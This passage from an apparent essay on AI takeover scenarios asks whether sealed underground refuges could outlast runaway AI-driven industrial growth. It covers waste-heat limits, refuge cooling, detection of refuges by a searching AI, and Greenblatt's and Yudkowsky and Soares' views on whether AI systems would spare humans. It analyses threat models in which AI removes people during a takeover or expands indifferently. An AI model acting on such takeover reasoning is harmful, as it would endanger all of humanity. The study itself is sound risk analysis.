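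Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that solar and wind power would add much less heat, because they redirect energy that the Earth already receives. But at an average of 40 watts per square metre, solar panels would have to cover 150 million square kilometres, an area equal to all the land on Earth, to supply the same 6,000 terawatts. About eight doublings would therefore be enough either to heat the planet severely or to cover its land with panels.

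If electricity followed Binder's schedule for its first two doublings and then doubled every year, it would reach that level about 12 years after the build-out began. If the heat then stayed constant, the oceans would take decades to warm fully, but a few more doublings would more than offset that delay. MIRI's account suggests the planet could become uninhabitable within four months, which would require energy use to double about every two weeks from today's level. No estimate based on existing machinery is nearly that fast. Boiling the oceans would take much longer than making the air lethal, because it needs about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in 1,000 years.

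A deep refuge might still cope with a very hot surface. By the formula for soil, heat from above would take about 600 years to reach 100 m down at half its full strength. The refuge would have trouble with its own heat much sooner. The underground farm for 1,000 people described earlier gives off about 10 megawatts, and the refuge would have to pump that heat out to somewhere hotter. The least power this could take is:

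pump power = *Q* × (*T*_out − *T*_in) / *T*_in

Here *Q* is the rate at which heat has to leave, and the temperatures are in kelvin. To stay at 25 °C inside, the refuge would need at least 1.2 megawatts of power if it was 60 °C outside, and 5.9 megawatts if it was 200 °C. Real heat pumps need two or three times as much. So heat alone need not make a refuge impossible, though the occupants would depend on machines that could never stop for long.

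Mining and construction are harder to withstand, because cooling doesn't help if machines dig up the site. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for the early years of such a transformation but doubtful if the industry eventually uses the whole surface.

### How much time a refuge would gain

The dust from an asteroid settles whatever happens on the ground, so waiting will help survivors. Industrial growth might not end on its own, which is the main reason to doubt premise 4. The table applies the earlier formula for a doubling pressure, *D* × log₂*k*, to the estimates above and to ordinary economic growth of about 3% a year. *D* is the doubling time, and *k* is the ratio of the pressure people can withstand in the refuge to the pressure they can withstand in the open.

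| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time gained if *k* = 10 | Time gained if *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Duckweed | 7 days | 20 days |
| 6 months | Robots that pay for themselves | 20 months | 5 years |
| 1 year | Automated industry with 2017 methods | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 2 years | The same without fossil fuels | 6.6 years | 20 years |
| 23 years | 3% growth a year | 76 years | 229 years |

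At Binder's main rate, even a refuge a thousand times as tolerant as open country would outlast it by only ten years, so children born when the surface became lethal would still be children when the refuge failed.

Growth of this kind also comes with little warning. If industry takes land at random and the area it covers doubles every year, half the land is still free one year before all of it is taken. Three years before, seven-eighths is still free, and a remote valley might seem safe.

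Premise 4 is the weakest of the four if the growth continues. If the growth stops in time, the refuge might last indefinitely, so its survival depends largely on whether anything would stop the growth.

### An opponent that can search

Unlike an asteroid, an AI might search for survivors. With satellites and drones, it could search much faster than the hunters who eventually found the last moa.

A sealed refuge would be difficult to hide from an AI because it would give off waste heat. If 10 megawatts escaped through one hectare of ground, each square metre would emit about 1,000 watts, as much as it receives from the midday sun. Spreading the heat over a few square kilometres would make it much fainter, but would require more pipes and pumps.

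The skills needed to maintain a refuge could also make it a target. MIRI's argument about rivals applies mainly to people who could build another powerful AI. A sealed refuge needs engineers and probably computers, so its occupants would look more dangerous to an AI than a band of hunter-gatherers would. Hunter-gatherers, however, can't survive without a habitable landscape.

On the other hand, a few thousand people with no chip factory would pose little threat to an AI that already ran the world's industry, so it might have no reason to look for them. An AI seems more likely to remove people deliberately during a takeover, while they could still fight back, than long afterwards. The danger from indifference lasts longer. A refuge contains a tiny share of the Earth's rock and metal, so an AI would not need to seek it out, but an industry that used all of the planet's material would eventually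 reach it.

### Where growth might stop

Physical limits would eventually stop any repeated doubling on one planet, but they would save people only if growth stopped at a level that a refuge could withstand. Growth could continue past that level because machines can work in conditions that people can't. Many computer chips, for example, run at 80 °C or more.

Zhu and Zhu describe four possible paths for energy use, and in three of them it stays below the level at which the Earth's ecosystems collapse. Their essay is speculative. It assumes, without giving measurements, that AI would save large amounts of energy by replacing wasteful human organisations. They also treat ecological collapse as the limit, which suits a civilisation that needs a living planet, but indifferent machines might have no reason to stop there. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, by Abbot and Malani,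 uses simple economic and physical models to study the same waste-heat limit on growth in general.

If growth did level off at, say, twice what people in the open could bear, a good refuge would save humans from extinction. Its occupants would be like the microbes that still live in mud away from oxygen, except that the people would have to supply their own food.

Growth might also stop because some work still needed people. Binder calculates that if humans had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is 4.3 doublings, well short of the 8.2 that would heat the planet by 9 °C. The AI systems would also have a practical reason to keep their workers alive. Binder expects machines to take over the remaining tasks by then, so the labor shortage may only delay growth. If the shortage did last, people would survive because their work was needed, rather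 than because of a refuge or restraint.

People or AI systems might choose to limit growth. Binder thinks such limits would be hard to keep, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that did not. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a summary of an interview with Binder, says competition makes low-growth restraint unstable. This reasoning is strongest when many countries or AI systems compete. A single AI in full control would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could stop growing if its goals gave it a reason to.

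Industry could also move into space, where there is far more energy and material than on Earth. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) proposes sending a small set of simple machines to the Moon and having each generation build a more advanced one. The plan suggests that industry could expand into space without first using up the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI would start on Earth, and that leaving the planet alone would slow it down.

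Even an industry in space could harm the Earth if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. The builders would have to choose to leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight. The book's supplement notes that this gap would have to follow the planet around its orbit, which is difficult to arrange for collectors closer to the Sun. Infrared radiation from the collectors could also overheat the Earth unless the builders aimed it carefully. If the collectors instead left the Earth dark and cold, an underground refuge with its own nuclear power might do better than one on an overheated planet, because it could easily get rid of its waste heat. But this darkness would not lift after two years, as the darkness after the Chicxulub impact may have.

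Slow change would give people the best chance of saving themselves. Warming from industrial heat would go from 1 °C to 18 °C in just over four doublings. If energy use doubled every year, people would have about four years to move farms and towns towards the poles, compared with almost a century if it grew at 3% a year. Refuges have always made this kind of relocation possible, but it helps only while some habitable place remains.

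### Why AI systems might spare people

Ryan Greenblatt is less pessimistic than MIRI in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Greenblatt agrees that if AI systems had all the power and no reason to keep people alive, industrial expansion would probably kill everyone. But Greenblatt argues that sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach. Even a very weak motive might therefore be enough for them to keep people alive.

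Such a motive could come from training or from the prospect of reward. For example, the AI might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive. Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance of at least a small motive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive would fail to protect people. That gives about a 68% chance that the motive exists and is enough to protect them (0.85 × 0.8). After adding the risks of a violent takeover and of AI systems that actively want people dead, Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. Greenblatt acknowledges in the notes that these figures are guesses, and they apply only if a takeover happens.

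Yudkowsky and Soares don't dispute that sparing people would take little energy. Keeping eight billion people alive takes about 800 gigawatts of food energy, a trivial amount for a civilisation that can harvest a star. But they argue that being easy to do is not a reason to do something, just as most people never feed the nearest anthill. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth to $77 of a billionaire's $170 billion, which the billionaire can easily afford but won't give away just because someone asks.

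The disagreement is therefore mainly about motives, and the result depends heavily on what is assumed about them. One reader of Greenblatt's notes thought there was at most a 10 to 15% chance that an AI would care even a little. If that chance is 12% and the failure rate is still 20%, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from 68% to about 10%. Evidence from fossils and past refuges can't settle which figure is closer to the truth.

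Greenblatt describes three ways a small motive could fail to protect people. The AI systems might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed too long. They might be competing so hard that none could slow down without falling behind. Or they might never get around to something so unimportant to them, as human organisations often neglect tasks that need few resources but fall outside their usual work.

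AI systems with only a weak motive to spare people might also protect them without protecting the planet. Greenblatt suggests that AI systems could boil the oceans and destroy the rest of life while keeping humans in a shelter. Such a shelter would resemble a refuge from the inside, but it would last only as long as the AI systems chose to maintain it. A weak motive might be more likely to suffice if people had already built a refuge that could run on its own, because the AI systems would only have to leave it alone, rather than build a shelter and keep it supplied.
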